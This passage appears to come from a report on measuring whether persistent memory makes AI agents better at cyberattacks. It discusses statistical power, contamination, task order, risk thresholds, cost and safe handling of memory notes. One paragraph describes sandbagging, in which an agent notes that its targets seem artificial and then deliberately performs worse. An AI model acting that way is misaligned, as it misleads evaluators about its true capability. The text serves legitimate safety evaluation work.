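| Novice | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Expert | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Gap between them | 30 points | 15 points | |

Memory helps both novices and experts, but it helps novices more and halves the gap between them. It has replaced only part of the operator's skill, since novices whose agents have memory still do slightly worse than experts whose agents don't.

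When success rates are near 0% or 100%, percentage points and odds can give different answers about whether memory helps novices or experts more. Odds are the number of successes per failure. Suppose memory raised novices' success rate from 20% to 35% and experts' from 80% to 90%. Novices would gain more in percentage points, 15 against 10, but experts' odds would rise from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25, compared with about 2.15 for novices. In the table's example, novices' odds rise by a factor of 3.3 and experts' by 1.5, so both scales support the same conclusion. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by choosing tasks that even experts often fail.

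The table also can't show whether success rates rose over the series of tasks, because each figure is an average over the whole series. Novices could average 45% by succeeding at that rate throughout, as they might if the agent started with an expert's notes and learned nothing more. They could also average 45% by starting at 20% and rising steadily to 70%, and only this second pattern would support the growth claim.

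To tell these patterns apart, the evaluator can compare the two conditions at each position t in the series:

D(t) = p₁(t) − p₀(t),

where p₁ is the success rate with memory kept and p₀ the rate with memory cleared. If the agent merely inherited good notes, D stays at 25 points throughout. If it learns, D starts at zero and reaches 50 points by the end. The average is 25 in both cases, so a single score cannot distinguish them.

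The later tasks must be new to the agent and should vary in how closely they resemble the earlier ones. The experiments on self-revision suggest that lessons help less as tasks become less alike, so testing only on tasks similar to the first would probably exaggerate the growth an attacker could expect. Reporting results separately for similar and dissimilar tasks would show how much the lessons help with each.

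### Chance, contamination and task order

He, Dong and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers ran the same attack scenario 100 times with each agent. The agents' success rates ranged from 25% to 85%. The survey uses this as evidence that single runs are unreliable, but the range shows differences between agents and not how much one agent varies from run to run. (The numbers are also slightly inconsistent, since the survey speaks of 400 runs in total and of five agents.)

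The conclusion is right for a simpler reason. A single run can only succeed or fail. If an evaluator ran the weakest and strongest of these agents once each, the strongest would come out ahead 64% of the time, the two would tie about 32% of the time, and the weakest would come out ahead 4% of the time. Smaller differences between agents are much harder to detect.

The narrowing of the gap is even harder to measure because it combines four uncertain success rates. With 100 independent results in each group, the 15-point narrowing in the worked example would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a narrowing of this size, an evaluator would need roughly 310 results per group, or about 1,250 in all.

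Even that is too few if the results come from long series, because results within a series are not independent. One wrong note written after the second task may cause failures in many later tasks, and one capable novice may do well throughout. If results from the same series had a correlation of 0.1, a series of 20 tasks would provide about as much information as seven independent tasks. Each group would then need about 45 series, each with its own operator and a memory that starts empty.

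Contamination, in which a model already knows a benchmark's answers from its training, is the other problem for which the survey gives figures. He, Dong and colleagues cite a comparison of the same agent on a fixed benchmark and in live competitions. The researchers who ran it identified 71 cases of memorisation, and success fell when they removed them. The survey's text gives the fall as 29%, but a chart caption gives it as 29 percentage points. An agent that scored 60% would drop to about 43% on the first reading and 31% on the second.

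An evaluator who draws tasks from old public contests should expect some contamination, because many solutions have been published. One project in the survey trained a model on 6,188 published write-ups of solutions to 4,610 CTF problems from 543 competitions.

Contamination tends to make the effect of memory look smaller than it is. If a model has memorised the solutions to 30% of the tasks, it solves them with or without memory across sessions, so a 20-point gain on the remaining tasks appears as only 14 points overall. Memory can also contaminate the test itself by carrying over the answer to a later task, either because two tasks overlap or because somebody forgot to clear it between series. That would exaggerate the benefit. Fresh, private tasks help with both problems, but an evaluator who replaces all of them every year can't compare results across years. Keeping some of the private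 tasks unchanged would allow that comparison, as long as nobody publishes them.

The order of the tasks matters because their difficulty can vary widely. On Cybench, according to the survey, the time until people first solved a task varied by a factor of 747. If the hardest tasks come first, any agent will seem to improve, even one without memory. Subtracting the success rate of the agent without memory, as D does, removes this false trend.

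The order of tasks also affects what the agent learns, and subtraction does not remove this effect. An agent that meets two similar tasks in succession may learn a useful lesson early, but in another order it might form a false generalisation and apply it for the rest of the series. The evaluator should therefore use many random orders, and the same ones in both conditions. Rotating a list of 20 tasks so that each takes every position once also works, but it keeps the same tasks next to each other, so random orders are safer when neighbouring tasks are related.

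A long series of sessions also creates a risk of the "sandbagging" that OpenAI's framework warns of, in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use. An agent with memory could record in one session that its targets appear to be artificial, and read that note at the start of every later session. If it then tried less hard, its results would look like a failure to learn. Evaluators can look for such notes because memory is usually stored as plain text, but an agent might reach the same conclusion in each session without writing it down.

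### A single threshold or a graded measure

A threshold can quickly stop being informative, as events in 2026 showed. On August 7, OpenAI placed earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol at High in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and was still unsure about Astra. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first model at that level.

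Critical is the highest level on the scale, so a stronger model can't be rated any higher, and Astra gets the same rating with a year of accumulated notes as with none. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to develop the framework to better reflect future models and the environments they work in. That could include memory, although the announcement doesn't mention it.

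A practical advantage of thresholds is that a company knows when to act. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. A company that published only a curve could always argue that the latest rise was too small to require action, which is harder to argue with a threshold set in advance.

But a line makes small differences look important and hides larger ones. Suppose the line is at 50% and an agent's true success rate is 47%. On a test of 100 independent tasks, the agent would still reach the line about three times in ten. Adding memory could also raise an agent's success rate from 51% to 90% without changing its official level.

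Guru and colleagues also divide their risk score for banned accounts into low, medium, high and critical tiers, which creates a similar problem. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of less than 6 points in the average would produce the whole reported increase in accounts at medium risk or above. A reader who saw only the tiers might imagine a much larger shift.

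Definitions also change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.3 by late May and version 3.4 in July. Version 3.3 revised at least one threshold. If evaluators publish only whether a model crossed the threshold in force at the time, later readers cannot tell whether it would have crossed the next one. If evaluators also publish the underlying success rates, readers can work it out.

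The better choice is to measure on a graded scale and then set thresholds on it for decisions. The evaluator would publish the success rates for all four groups, the change in D over the series and the margins of error. A company or regulator could then act if, for example, novices with an agent matched experts working without AI. This would extend OpenAI's approach to biology, where the definition already includes novices. Memory would be one of the conditions under which evaluators measure risk and would not need to be a threshold itself. Anthropic's policy provides for risk reports and their external review, and those reports would be a natural place to publish the results.

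### Cost and the danger of the test itself

Such a test would be expensive, mostly because of the people involved. With the agent working alone, 45 series of 20 tasks in two conditions would take 1,800 runs. At $50 a run, about the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of Zero Energy, the computing would cost $90,000. That is slightly less than Anthropic spent on usage to find the weakness in HAWK. A large AI company can afford that, but a university group might not be able to.

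With operators, 45 series in each of four groups would require 180 people, somewhat more than the 157 in RAND's trial. At an hour per task, they would work 3,600 hours in total, and experienced security professionals are expensive. Repeating this for every model would make little sense. OpenAI already distinguishes between automated tests, which it runs on every model its framework covers, and "deep dives", which may involve human experts or outside evaluators. The agent-only comparison could be one of the automated tests, followed by a trial with people if it showed substantial growth. If agents working alone showed no growth, that would not prove that memory does nothing for novices, but it would make a large effect less likely.

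Evaluators could reduce the cost further by replacing operators with written briefs, one containing what a novice would know and the other an expert's assessment of the target. Fan and colleagues ran a simple version of this by testing with and without a description of the flaw. Using briefs avoids the problem of operators learning during the test, but it also means no operator is there to notice that the agent has gone wrong.

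Partial credit is another way to learn more from each run. He, Dong and colleagues found that 11 of the 19 benchmarks they reviewed mainly used binary results or pass@k, which give no credit to an agent that almost succeeds. Scoring separate stages takes more work, and the scores can mislead. On one benchmark with six stages, agents averaged 0.41 per stage, yet fully autonomous agents completed fewer than 6% of the attacks. Stage scores can show where memory helps, but evaluators should report them alongside complete successes.

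The test's danger is a more serious objection than its cost. Notes that help an agent on targets it has never seen would also help an attacker, so the clearer the evidence of growth, the more harm an attacker could do with the notes. They would also be far smaller than a model's weights and easier to copy. Using practice systems with invented flaws makes individual notes less useful elsewhere, but any general lesson that carries over to new practice targets might carry over to real ones.

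Evaluators can limit this danger by treating the store as they would treat the most capable models. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI required stronger isolation for work that runs model-written code, and designed its network controls so that a single failure would not give access to the internet. It also monitors training and testing that involve tools, and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, which would raise the $90,000 in the example to about $108,000. OpenAI also said it would recommend security controls to outside testers for high-risk evaluations.

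The evaluator can also delete the memory store when the test ends and publish only the scores. Deletion makes it harder for others to check the result, so an independent evaluator should first inspect the notes for leaked answers and confirm that the agent used the notes. An organisation without secure facilities could instead measure how well the agent learns from ordinary programming bugs. The resulting notes would be much less dangerous, but the test wouldn't show whether the same agent learns as well from attacks.
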